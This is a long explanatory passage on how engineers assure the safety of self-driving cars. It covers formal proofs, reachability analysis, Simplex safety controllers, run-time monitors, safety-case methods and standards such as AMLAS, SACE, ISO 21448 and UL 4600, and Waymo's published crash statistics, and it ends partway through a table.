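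In the 2017 paper, Mobileye argues that regulators should set the values, with different ones for wet roads, ice and snow. *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (Shashua, 2017) presented RSS as a way to start that discussion with regulators and the rest of the industry. Mobileye has since made RSS part of a broader method that covers several types of risk, described in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024). In a 2025 talk, Shashua assigned RSS to planning errors and also required the whole system to fail less often than human drivers, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*. Showing that a system meets the second requirement again takes statistical evidence.

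Leaving the values to regulators is reasonable, because the acceptable trade-off between safety and traffic flow is not a mathematical question. But the proof then cannot show that the values are safe enough. The pedestrian behind the van is an example. RSS generally requires a car to allow for hidden road users moving at any reasonable speed. But for a child behind a parked car, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the car assume that the child will not step into its path. The car must brake once the child is visible. If it responds properly and still hits the child, it is not responsible under RSS.

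A regulator could instead require cars to assume that someone may step out at walking pace, but cars would then have to slow down beside every van. NHTSA raised the same kind of choice when it asked whether the Waymo car in the Santa Monica crash was cautious enough near a school.

### Calculating everywhere the car could go

RSS uses rules simple enough for a proof on paper. Reachability analysis uses a computer to handle more complicated models. The computer calculates a set that contains every state the car could reach from a range of starting conditions within a given time. If no state in that set is a collision, the modeled car cannot collide within that time from any of those starting conditions.

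Suppose a car is moving at 13.6 to 14.2 m/s, starts braking after 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and brakes at 6 to 8 m/s². It will stop after 12.9 to 19.6 metres. If a pedestrian is standing 20 metres away, the car stops in time for all of the infinitely many combinations of those values. If she is 16 metres away, some combinations end in a collision. Calculating the two extremes is enough here, but with steering, tyre forces and several vehicles, engineers may not know which combination is the worst.

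*Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (Fan, Qi and Mitra, 2017) combines simulation with proof. The software simulates the path from one starting point, calculates how far paths from nearby starting points could drift from it, and draws a tube of that width around it. If the tube contains no collision, all the nearby starting points are safe. If the simulated path itself leads to a collision, the software has found a real failure. Otherwise it divides the range of starting points into smaller parts and tries again.

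They applied this to cars braking one behind another on a motorway at 30 m/s. They divided initial gaps of 40 to 50 metres and reaction times of 0.7 to 2.4 seconds into 170 combinations of narrow ranges. For each combination, the software either proved that there would be no collision or calculated an upper limit on the impact speed. The limit was 17.5 m/s for a gap of 40 to 41 metres and a reaction time of 2.3 to 2.4 seconds. Weighting each limit by how often drivers have those gaps and reaction times gave an average of 2.86 m/s. The calculation treats gaps and reaction times as independent, so the true average would be higher if drivers who follow closely also tend to react slowly.

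Keeping the tube narrow is difficult because a simple upper limit on the drift grows exponentially with time. If the growth rate is 2 per second, an uncertainty of 10 centimetres becomes 40 metres after three seconds, and the tube covers the whole road. Fan and colleagues therefore look for tighter limits.

When only a simulator is available, with no equations for the car, the width can be estimated from (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) simulations. Here ε is the share of starting points for which the estimate may be wrong, and δ is the accepted chance that the true share is larger. With δ at 5 percent, this is the rule of three again, so 300 simulations are enough for 95 percent confidence that the width is right for at least 99 percent of starting points. The guarantee is therefore partly statistical, and it covers the simulator rather than the real car.

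### Why nobody can verify everything

A driving system combines continuous motion with switches between modes such as cruising and braking. Whether such a system can ever reach an unsafe state is undecidable, meaning no program can answer correctly for every system. Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proved in 1995 that this is true even for models with little more than several clocks and one stopwatch.

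Undecidability does not prevent proofs about particular systems. Fan and colleagues limit the time period and use software that always finishes if the system is safe or unsafe by some margin, but may run forever on borderline cases. Software can also calculate a set that is larger than the true set of states the system can reach, which is enough to prove safety but can raise false alarms. This larger set is often the only option. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* that even for linear equations, an exact set is available only if the equations have a special structure.

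Questions about a fixed neural network are decidable but can take too long to answer. Many networks consist of units that output either their input or zero. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to such a network within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits. Every known method that solves all such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. If engineers fix which units pass on their input, the network becomes linear and the question is easy, but a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 such patterns, or about 10^90. Verification tools can rule out large groups of patterns at once, so many real problems take far less work than checking every pattern.

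Musau and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most verification methods could not scale to real-world networks, which may have millions or billions of parameters. In 2025, Cleaveland and colleagues still avoided this problem by using measured detection rates to verify automatic braking instead of analysing the network.

A proof also requires a mathematical definition of what the network should do, which faster tools would not provide. Engineers can state that a small change in brightness must not change the output. But to prove that a network detects every pedestrian, they would need a formula for which images contain one, and they train networks because nobody can write that formula.

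### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex design lets a car use a controller that nobody can verify. A complex controller normally drives, and a simpler safety controller takes over if a check shows that the next command could lead to danger. If engineers can verify the check and the safety controller, they don't need to know how the complex controller works.

Musau and colleagues tested a safety check that runs during driving on a one-tenth-scale model car, in simulation and on hardware. A complex controller issued a command 20 times a second. The check used reachability analysis to work out where the car could go in the next second if it kept following that command. It assumed other cars would keep their speed and direction. If the car's possible positions overlapped with an obstacle, a wall or another car's possible positions, a safety controller took over. The safety controller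 handed back control only after 30 safe commands in a row, which took 1.5 seconds.

They tried three main controllers in simulated races with different speeds, obstacles and numbers of opponents. Each combination had five one-minute runs. Their published collision rates add up as follows:

| Main controller | Runs with a collision without Simplex | Runs with a collision with Simplex |
|---|---|---|
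| Follows a fixed path | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network steering from camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Steers towards the widest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Simplex helped the first two controllers greatly, but the third did worse with it. All ten of its collisions came in the runs at the lowest speed with the fewest opponents, where it had not crashed without Simplex. The safety controller was probably the cause. The check rated only about 17 percent of the main controller's commands as safe in those runs, so the safety controller must have done most of the driving. Musau and colleagues describe the safety controller, a slower version of the third controller, as effective but not perfect. They had not verified it because their aim was to study the check. A company that adds a safety controller therefore has to test how often it causes crashes as well as how often it prevents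 them.

The check also had to finish within 25 milliseconds for each command, half the interval between commands. It first calculated a rough, larger-than-necessary set of positions the car could reach, then repeated the calculation with steps half as long each time. It stopped when it estimated that there was not enough time for another repetition. Every completed set contains all the reachable positions, so a shortage of time makes the check more cautious instead of less safe.

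The check never stops halfway through a calculation, however, so it sometimes runs late. On the model car's own computer, it missed at most 0.03 percent of its deadlines on average with a limit of 25 milliseconds, which at 20 checks a second is about one late result every three minutes. With a limit of 10 milliseconds, it missed up to 1.6 percent, or about one every three seconds. The computer ran ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee when a program will run. A real car would need an operating system that does, and a rule for handling late results, such as switching to the safety controller.

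Uncertainty about the car itself was a bigger problem. When Musau and colleagues allowed the values in their model of the car to vary by 45 percent, the total area of its possible positions grew from 2.9 to 47.7, and the main controller's share of the driving fell from 80 to 38 percent. When they also used a realistic estimate of the car's position, that share fell to 1.6 percent. Allowing for everything engineers don't know makes the check very cautious, but leaving some of it out may cause the check to miss dangers.

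The model car never drove faster than 1.5 m/s, so looking one second ahead gave it enough time to stop. A full-sized car braking from 50 km/h at 7 m/s² needs about two seconds, plus the delay before braking, and its possible positions spread out further in that time. Musau and colleagues could eliminate the remaining collisions by looking much further ahead, but the safety controller then drove the car far more often.

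### Monitors and false alarms

The check in a Simplex design is one kind of run-time monitor. Other monitors detect unfamiliar images or computations that are about to miss their deadlines. Many older monitors detect faults such as a crashed processor, but faults are a minority of the problems in automated driving. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, studied more than 2,500 disengagements that companies reported to California for 2021. Functional insufficiencies, such as failing to predict that a pedestrian would cross, caused about five times as many disengagements as faults did. The ratio is approximate because the companies' descriptions were often ambiguous.

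Designers can use RSS as a monitor by blocking any command that breaks its limits. They can also install two perception systems and let the car drive only where both find free space. This catches obstacles that one system misses, but a false alarm from either system also blocks the car. If each system wrongly reports an obstacle 1 percent of the time, and never at the same time as the other, false alarms block the car 2 percent of the time.

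Another option is to run several complete driving systems and choose between them. Fu and colleagues ran three existing systems through the same simulated scenes and found shortcomings that a well-timed switch to another system could have mitigated. A majority vote would not work well, because two good systems may choose different safe paths, such as stopping behind a van or passing it. Instead, they propose having each system evaluate the others' plans and descriptions of the scene. However, the systems did not control the simulated car, so the experiment does not show how well it would have driven after a switch.

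Most of the alarms from a monitor that checks for danger during driving can be false, because danger is rare. Suppose a monitor detects 95 percent of dangerous frames and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of safe ones. If one frame in 10,000 is dangerous, a million frames include 100 dangerous ones. The monitor flags 95 of those, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 safe frames, so about 99 percent of its alarms are false. At ten frames a second, it raises about 360 false alarms an hour. For half of its alarms to be real, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 safe frames.

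Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LSRE*, built a monitor for rules that are hard to express as formulas, such as stopping for a school bus or making way for an ambulance. Large vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, can apply such rules but are slow. The researchers therefore used one to label every tenth frame of their training data, then trained a small classifier to reproduce those labels. The classifier takes as input the output of a network that also predicts how the scene will change over the next 50 frames.

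The small monitor took a median of 9.4 milliseconds per frame, compared with 2.9 seconds for a large model in the cloud. At 50 km/h, the car travels 13 centimetres while waiting for the small monitor and 41 metres while waiting for the large model. The large model's time includes network delay, and the small monitor ran on a workstation rather than a car's computer. In simulated scenes similar to its training data, the small monitor detected 94 percent of dangerous frames, slightly more than the large model. In scenes with only ten training clips each, it detected 87 percent, slightly fewer than the large model. On average, it gave its first warning 2.5 seconds before the danger began.

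In half an hour of normal simulated driving, the classifier raised false alarms in 8.3 percent of frames. A filter that ignores small fluctuations reduced this to 0.98 percent, almost the same rate as in the example above. In the main test scenes, more than 60 percent of the frames were dangerous, so most alarms were real. If only one frame in 10,000 were dangerous, about 99 percent of the alarms would be false, even with the filter. The share could be higher, because Cheng and colleagues measured the 94 percent detection rate without the filter, which may also suppress or delay real alarms.

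A monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the car's response is mild. In the example, there are about 105 false alarms for every real one. Stopping each time is worthwhile only if each real danger averted is at least 105 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop. Slowing down slightly does much less harm than stopping. Koopman and colleagues suggest keeping a car below 20 km/h in many situations that engineers have not yet analysed in detail, because at that speed it can stop quickly and is unlikely to kill a pedestrian.

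### When stopping is dangerous

If slowing down is not enough, the last resort is usually a minimal-risk manoeuvre (MRM), in which the ADS brings the car to a safe stop. The car may stop in its lane, pull over to the kerb or continue to a better place. Reaching a better place may mean driving for longer with a system that is no longer working properly.

Stopping in the lane is the simplest manoeuvre, but it can be the most dangerous. If a car stops on a motorway just beyond a bend, drivers behind may see it from only 80 metres away. A driver who is travelling at 108 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 109 metres to stop, and would hit the stationary car at about 73 km/h. Stopping on a railway crossing, in a tunnel or in front of a fire station can also be worse than driving on. Braking too hard is another risk. In the scenario that Fan and colleagues analysed,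 the middle of three cars hits the one ahead if it brakes too gently and is hit from behind if it brakes too hard.

"Minimal risk" therefore depends on where the car is and what has failed. A car that has lost one camera may be able to drive to the next exit, but one that has lost all its sensors may have only a few seconds before it has to stop. Engineers have to analyse combinations of location and failure in advance and make sure the car keeps enough sensors, computing power and braking ability for the manoeuvre it would choose. They also need to count the risk to passengers and other drivers each time a false alarm triggers an MRM.

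### When many cars need help at once

A stopped car often needs a human to get it moving again. Waymo employs remote workers who provide information when its cars request help, while the software still controls the steering and brakes. This works well as long as only a few cars need help at the same time.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. A few days later, Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 such lights on the day of the power cut. But the cars sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the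 congestion.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a company has 800 cars and 30 remote workers, and each request takes one minute. If every car needs help once every two hours, about seven requests arrive each minute and the workers can handle them. If a blackout makes every car ask for help after every five minutes of driving, the workers can still answer only 30 requests a minute. Each answer keeps one car moving for five minutes, so about 150 cars are driving at any moment and the other 650 are stopped. The average wait is about 22 minutes. To prevent a queue, the company would need at least 133 workers.

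A company that plans staffing from average demand assumes that its cars will need help at different times. A blackout is a common cause that makes them all need help at once, much as thick fog can make several sensors fail together. Blocked junctions also cause the most trouble for other drivers and emergency services during a blackout. A safety case that relies on remote help should therefore state the number of workers, the longest acceptable wait, and what the cars will do if nobody answers.

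After the blackout, Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The cars would then send fewer requests to remote workers, who would be free to help the cars that need them. The change also removes a human check from some of the cars' decisions, so its effect on safety depends on how often the workers had been correcting the cars rather than confirming their choices.

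## How does a safety case argue from incomplete evidence?

Mileage, simulations, perception tests, timing measurements and proofs each cover part of a car's behaviour, and each rests on assumptions that may be wrong. A safety case has to combine this evidence into one argument and state the assumptions where a critic can find them.

### An argument for one pedestrian

Some people step out too close for any car to stop, so a defensible claim covers only certain conditions. Suppose the claim is that, on a dry street within the ODD, the car hits at most one in 2,000 people who step out from behind a parked vehicle at least 16 metres ahead. This collision rate comes from the earlier estimate of one serious injury per 200 million miles.

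The planner keeps the car to 40 km/h beside any vehicle that hides the road edge. If the brakes act within half a second of the pedestrian appearing, the car travels 5.6 metres before braking and 8.8 metres while braking at 7 m/s². It stops after 14.4 metres, with 1.6 metres to spare. The engineers allow 0.2 seconds for the cameras to capture an image in which perception can recognise her, and 0.3 seconds for the computer and brakes to respond.

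| Part | Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Recognises the pedestrian in an image taken within 0.2 seconds | 10,000 independent labelled encounters without a miss | Few of the encounters involve children or wheelchair users, and annotators may have overlooked people |
| Planning | Keeps to 40 km/h beside the parked vehicle, then brakes at 7 m/s² | 30,000 simulated encounters without a failure, and braking tests on a track | Real vans may hide more of the street than simulated ones |
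| Timing | The brakes act within 0.3 seconds of that image | 30,000 replayed encounters without a late command | The replays may not match the car's own computer on a hot day in a crowded street |

The rule of three gives 95% upper bounds of 3 in 10,000 for perception failures and 1 in 10,000 each for planning and timing failures. The car hits the pedestrian only if at least one part fails, so the collision rate is at most the sum of these bounds, 5 in 10,000, even if the failures are related. But each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the total is only 85%. Raising it to 95% would take 37% more encounters in every test.

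The case needs further claims for everything outside these limits. If the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, the car hits her at about 28 km/h. On a wet street where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 17.9 metres to stop, so it would hit her even if she stepped out 16 metres ahead.

### How one assumption defeats the argument

Suppose the engineers replayed the 30,000 encounters on a data-centre computer, which issued every braking command within 0.2 seconds, and the brakes took another 0.1 seconds to act. The car's own computer can take twice as long. The brakes then act 0.7 seconds after the pedestrian appears, so the car needs 16.6 metres to stop and hits her at about 10 km/h.

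The argument fails because nobody showed that the car's computer is as fast as the test computer, even though every test result is genuine and the arithmetic is right. Running thirty million replays on the same test computer would not show this either. If the engineers also compressed the perception network to fit the car after testing it, the 10,000 perception results no longer apply to the network in the car. Two of the three parts can therefore lose their support because of one unstated assumption, that the tested system is the one in the car.

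Under *UL 4600*, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, an argument is valid if evidence supports every claim and that evidence rests on objective data, according to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026). The example fails this test, but a reviewer will notice only if someone has written down the missing claim about the two computers.

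*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) uses a method that Richard Hawkins and colleagues proposed in 2011 to look for missing claims. Engineers separately justify the context (the street is dry), the evidence (the labels are correct) and the reasoning (a fast replay means a fast response in the car). For each, they record the remaining doubts and explain why these are small enough to accept.

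### AMLAS and SACE

Researchers at the University of York have developed two methods for building such arguments. One of them, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), covers a single machine-learning component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the six stages of AMLAS with the example of a stop-sign detector.

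1. Scope: engineers work out what the car needs from the component. The detector must find a stop sign in 95 percent of frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1 percent of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.
2. Requirements: they translate these needs into machine-learning measures, here a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and list the weather and lighting in which the detector must achieve it.
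3. Data: they check that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The example car drives in Britain but the images come from Germany, so they remove signs that British roads don't have.
4. Learning: they train several models, record the reasons for their choices, and select one using internal test data.
5. Verification: they test the chosen model, independently of its development, on deliberately difficult images, such as partly hidden signs in fog and poor light.
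6. Deployment: they install the model on the car's hardware, check their assumptions about that hardware, and test again.

Developers have to address hardware at two of these stages. They must show during verification that the test platform is similar enough to the one in the car, and during deployment that any remaining difference does not compromise safety. The example car needs a lighter software library that stores the network's weights less precisely, so the developers repeat the verification tests on the car's own hardware. Either step should have revealed that the replay computer was faster than the car's.

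AMLAS specifies the kinds of data more precisely than the amount. The example lists six conditions, including four levels of rain and three levels of damage to the sign, which give up to 1,728 combinations. The developers need images of every combination that can occur, but one image of each would meet the requirement as written. To show a miss rate below 1 percent in every combination, they would need about 300 independent images of each, or more than 500,000 in total. Paterson and colleagues list how to justify data criteria on safety grounds as an open question.

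The example's accuracy requirements are also weak. If testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector could meet the 95 percent requirement while missing one sign in 20 completely. Mean average precision does not give the miss rate at the threshold the car uses, a weakness that Taylor and colleagues criticised. AMLAS requires developers to show that reaching the required score guarantees that the original safety requirements are met, but this is difficult with such a score.

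Paterson and colleagues report that Markus Borg and colleagues used AMLAS for an automatic emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and found AMLAS's repeated cycles of checking and revision important. Another group applied all six AMLAS stages to a wildfire alarm and built the argument around two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one. These cases show that developers can complete the process, but not whether systems developed this way have fewer accidents.

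The other York method, set out in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole vehicle and has eight stages. Developers define where the car will operate, identify hazardous scenarios, and specify how the car should behave to stay safe in them. They turn that behaviour into safety requirements, justify the design, and manage failures that could be dangerous. They also show that the car remains safe if it leaves its intended conditions, and verify the finished system.

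SACE leaves the data and training of individual components to AMLAS. Its main contribution for hardware is the rule that each safety requirement must keep its intent as engineers divide it among subsystems. In the pedestrian example, the limits on the cameras, the computer and the brakes must together preserve the half-second limit. Engineers must also look for common causes of failure at every level.

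The method starts from an accepted definition of "sufficiently safe" and covers only the work before release. It also focuses on one vehicle at a time, so developers could follow it and still miss a fleet-wide problem, such as the shortage of remote workers during San Francisco's blackout.

### What the standards contribute

York's methods are guidance that developers can combine with formal standards. Five standards are especially relevant to the pedestrian's case:

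| Standard | Edition | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018; third in draft | Faults in electronics and software, such as a failed processor |
| ISO 21448 | First edition, 2022; second in draft | Hazards without a fault, such as a network that misses a half-hidden child |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024 | Requirements, data, design, testing and evidence for AI in vehicles |
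| ISO/TS 5083 | First edition, April 2025; due for revision | Design, testing and later monitoring of the whole ADS |
| UL 4600 | First published 2020; third edition 2023 | The topics a complete safety case should cover, and how to assess it |

A late braking command could fall under ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, 2022), depending on the cause. ISO 26262 applies if a software bug delays the command, and ISO 21448 applies if the computer works as built but is too slow for a crowded street. Engineers who divide the work by standard have to make sure somebody covers both causes. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still in force, but a 12-week ballot on a draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* began on 14 October 2026.

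Ullrich and colleagues wrote in November 2024 that car standards lagged behind general AI standards in recognising how much safety depends on data and on the system's whole life cycle. ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) as ISO/PAS 8800 a month later. A draft abstract lists data quality and completeness and every phase of development and deployment among the document's subjects.

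ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers Level 3 systems, in which a human must take over on request, and Level 4 systems. It exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published, and ISO marked it for revision in December 2025.

These documents help developers find topics they have overlooked, but they do not specify how much evidence is enough. ISO 21448, for example, requires developers to define acceptance criteria, such as an acceptable accident rate, and show that the system meets them.

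### Where the doubts come from

Burton and Herd trace doubts about a safety case to the complexity of the environment, the task and the system. A city street is too varied to model completely, recognising pedestrians has no exact definition as a task, and a neural network is too complicated for engineers to predict all its errors. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) similarly argue that AI and more automation in an open environment create complexity, which makes safety harder to assure.

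The result is a gap between the failure rate that engineers estimate and the one that occurs on the road. Burton and Herd use a scale from the economist Sheila Dow to separate four levels of uncertainty. For the perception test, they might look like this:

- Level 1, chance: the same detector finds one pedestrian and misses a similar one.
- Level 2, statistical confidence: even 10,000 encounters without a miss leave an upper bound of 3 in 10,000.
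- Level 3, completeness of the evidence: the encounters may include too few children or narrow streets.
- Level 4, knowledge of the problem itself: engineers may not know which features of a person or street cause the detector to fail.

More tests of the same kind reduce statistical uncertainty but not the uncertainty at the last two levels. As an example of level 4, Burton and Herd give an incomplete understanding of what counts as a pedestrian. The car might mistake someone carrying a mattress for a moving mattress, and a test set contains such a person only if somebody thought to include one or the fleet encountered one by chance.

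They conclude that a convincing argument may be possible if engineers understand the system well but not its environment, or if the task is simple but the network is opaque. If the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, as with a large neural network driving freely through any city, they consider a convincing argument inconceivable with the methods of 2023. Nobody could justify calling such a car safe beforehand, even if it turned out to be safe.

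### Four ways to respond to a doubt

Engineers can gather more evidence, restrict the car's operational design domain, change the design, or monitor the car after release and revise the argument. The best choice depends on what is in doubt.

More evidence about the slow computer can be collected quickly. If each replay lasts five seconds, 30,000 replays on the car's own computer take about 42 hours. Other gaps in the evidence take much longer to close. Collecting 10,000 real encounters with wheelchair users could take years, and the car might still meet an unusual pedestrian unlike any of them.

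Restricting the ODD removes situations that the evidence does not cover. Burton and Herd recommend starting with restrictive conditions and relaxing them as experience reduces the doubts. This works when the car can recognise the boundary of its ODD and leave it safely. For example, a maker can exclude night driving because a clock and a light sensor can detect it, but it can't exclude streets where a child will run out because the car can't identify them in advance.

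A smaller ODD also leaves less usable evidence. If 4,000 of the 10,000 perception encounters were at night, excluding night driving leaves 6,000. The upper bound on the miss rate rises from 3 to 5 in 10,000, and the total for the whole argument rises to 7 in 10,000. The restricted car may well be safer, but the engineers need more daytime tests to support the original claim.

Changing the design can remove the need to resolve a doubt. Burton and Herd suggest requiring the car to detect all obstacles, human or not, so that its safety does not depend on the definition of a pedestrian. The car would then need to avoid the moving mattress whether or not it recognised the person carrying it, but it might also brake for a drifting plastic bag. In the timing example, lowering the speed beside parked vehicles from 40 to 38 km/h would let the car stop within 16 metres even with a total delay of 0.7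 seconds, though with only about 0.6 metres to spare.

The remaining option is to keep checking the argument after release. If new observations contradict an assumption, the company restricts the car or takes it off the road until it has a new argument. An update that improves one behaviour must also not make another worse.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* proposes a way to revise confidence during operation. Subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In a common version, r observations for a claim and s against it give:

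belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Suppose engineers claim that the car's braking commands arrive on time in crowded streets. Before any observations, uncertainty is 1. After 98 commands on time and none late, belief is 0.98 and uncertainty is 0.02. If the next 100 are all late, belief falls to 0.49, disbelief rises to 0.50 and uncertainty drops to 0.01. A single probability near 50 percent could mean either that the engineers had no data or that they had plenty of conflicting data.

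Such updates work only for events the car can record. It can log a late command, but not a pedestrian it never detected, unless another sensor or a person notices the miss. Monitoring also exposes the public to any remaining risk while evidence accumulates, so it can't replace a sound argument before release.

### Should confidence be a number?

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that safety cases combine test results and operational data into one quantitative claim. Kläs and colleagues say that other safety arguments include a failure rate calculated from tests but discuss wrong labels, run-time monitors and use outside the operational design domain only qualitatively. This can make a system look safer than it is, or make it impossible to justify a good one.

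Their example is a stop-sign detector that must miss a sign without warning in fewer than 2 of 1,000 images. They require 99.99 percent confidence. With 100,000 perfectly labelled test images and no use outside the ODD, the detector passes if it misses fewer than 149 signs. They then add complications one at a time and recalculate the highest miss rate that the tests may leave open:

| Added to the calculation | Highest permitted upper bound on the miss rate |
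|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.20% |
| 1 image in 2,000 comes from outside the ODD, where the detector always fails | 0.15% |
| A run-time check catches at least 30% of misses | 0.21% |
| Satellite positioning detects about half of the use outside the ODD | 0.25% |
| 1 label in 1,000 is wrong and hides a miss | 0.15% |

In the calculation, one wrong label in 1,000 cancels the combined benefit of the run-time check and satellite positioning, which a written list of doubts would not show. A company might therefore gain more from better labelling than from another monitor.

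The argument's weakness is the estimate of how often the car will leave the ODD, which comes partly from expert judgement. If 1 image in 500 comes from outside the ODD, instead of 1 in 2,000, those images alone use up the whole allowance unless something detects them, and even a perfect test result would not be enough. Kläs and colleagues want experts to be pessimistic enough to match the stated confidence level, but it is hard to see how anyone could justify 99.99 percent confidence in such a forecast. They also recommend software that detects unfamiliar images, but doubt that its effect belongs in the calculation because it is hard to measure.

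In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed techniques for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They showed that the techniques could produce implausible results, and found that the techniques' supporters usually offered illustrative examples instead of experiments. Burton and Herd point out that the calculations need reliable confidence values for each part of the argument, which people often have to supply by judgement.

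Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed a method called Assurance 2.0, argued in 2022 that no single measurement can express confidence in a safety case. They want engineers to write down potential counterarguments, called defeaters, and either answer them or openly accept the remaining doubt. In the pedestrian example, one defeater is "the replay computer was faster than the car's". This removes the reason for believing that the car is fast enough, though it doesn't show that the car is too slow.

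Suppose an assessor starts with 85 percent confidence in the argument and sees a 10 percent chance that this defeater is true. Subtracting that chance from the initial confidence gives a cautious figure of 75 percent. Engineers can see from the written defeater, but not from this figure, that a two-day test could settle the matter.

Assurance 2.0 still allows numbers. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the framework's tools, which include defeaters and methods for carrying confidence from the evidence up through the argument. The disagreement is over whether the final judgement can be a number.

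Numbers remain useful for doubts that engineers have decided to accept. Suppose a safety case contains 50 such doubts, each with a 1 percent chance of defeating the main claim. If they are independent, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one defeats it, even though each may look acceptable on its own. A sensible order is to look for defeaters first, resolve those that tests or design changes can resolve, and then estimate the total doubt from the rest. The estimate should be a range, since the individual probabilities are partly guesses.

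### Arguing towards a fixed conclusion

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to release the car. They start with the claim that the car is safe and look for evidence to support it, which makes them prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and trust evidence for what one already believes. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson raised this objection in 2011 and argued that engineers should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

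In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. A company whose test fleet has driven millions of miles without a serious crash could easily make the same assumption.

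Writing down defeaters is one remedy, because it makes searching for problems part of the engineers' work. In 2013, John Goodenough and colleagues proposed a related approach called eliminative induction, in which confidence grows as engineers rule out specific reasons for doubt. Ten thousand more encounters in sunny weather would then add little confidence, because they rule out no new doubts. But engineers may list only the doubts they can answer, and the number they eliminate depends on how finely they divide them.

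Independent people can help find the others. AMLAS keeps verification separate from development and tells testers to choose difficult data with an "adversarial mindset". UL 4600 calls for independent assessment of the safety case. An assessor who reads only the finished document may miss the problem with the replay computer, because every timing report in the document looks sound. Assessors therefore need access to the raw logs, the test equipment and the engineers who ran the tests.

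A company could also measure how well its reviewers find problems. Software testers sometimes plant known errors in a program and count how many their colleagues find. Suppose someone plants 10 flaws in a copy of the safety case, including a timing test run on the wrong computer. If the reviewers find 8 of them along with 12 genuine flaws, they have probably found about 80 percent of the genuine ones too, which suggests that about 3 remain hidden. The estimate is rough, and it is too optimistic if the genuine flaws are harder to spot than the planted ones, as flaws that nobody in the company has imagined probably are.

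## What do the records of driverless fleets show?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the vehicle, which the company calls rider-only miles. The safety case for those cars was a forecast that can be checked against their crash record, at least for the cities where they drove.

Waymo publishes the record on a web page called the Safety Impact Data Hub. It compares the fleet's crashes with a human benchmark, the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

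| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. For serious-injury crashes, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the intervals don't account for uncertainty in the human figures.

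These results have hardly changed as the fleet has driven more miles. In the data to March 2026, which covered 220.6 million miles, Waymo reported reductions of 94, 82 and 82 percent. The figures imply that the total number of serious-injury crashes was still three, with none in the additional 50 million miles.

When the count is only three, one more crash can change the result noticeably. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report to NHTSA of a crash one night in June 2026. A speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. The hub's Phoenix figures can include only one serious-injury crash, and that one was already counted in March, so they don't seem to include the June crash. Waymo takes the severity from police reports and lists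 a case as "unknown" until it has one. Adding the June crash would lower the reduction from 95 to 93 percent.

The record covers five areas:

| Area | Rider-only miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
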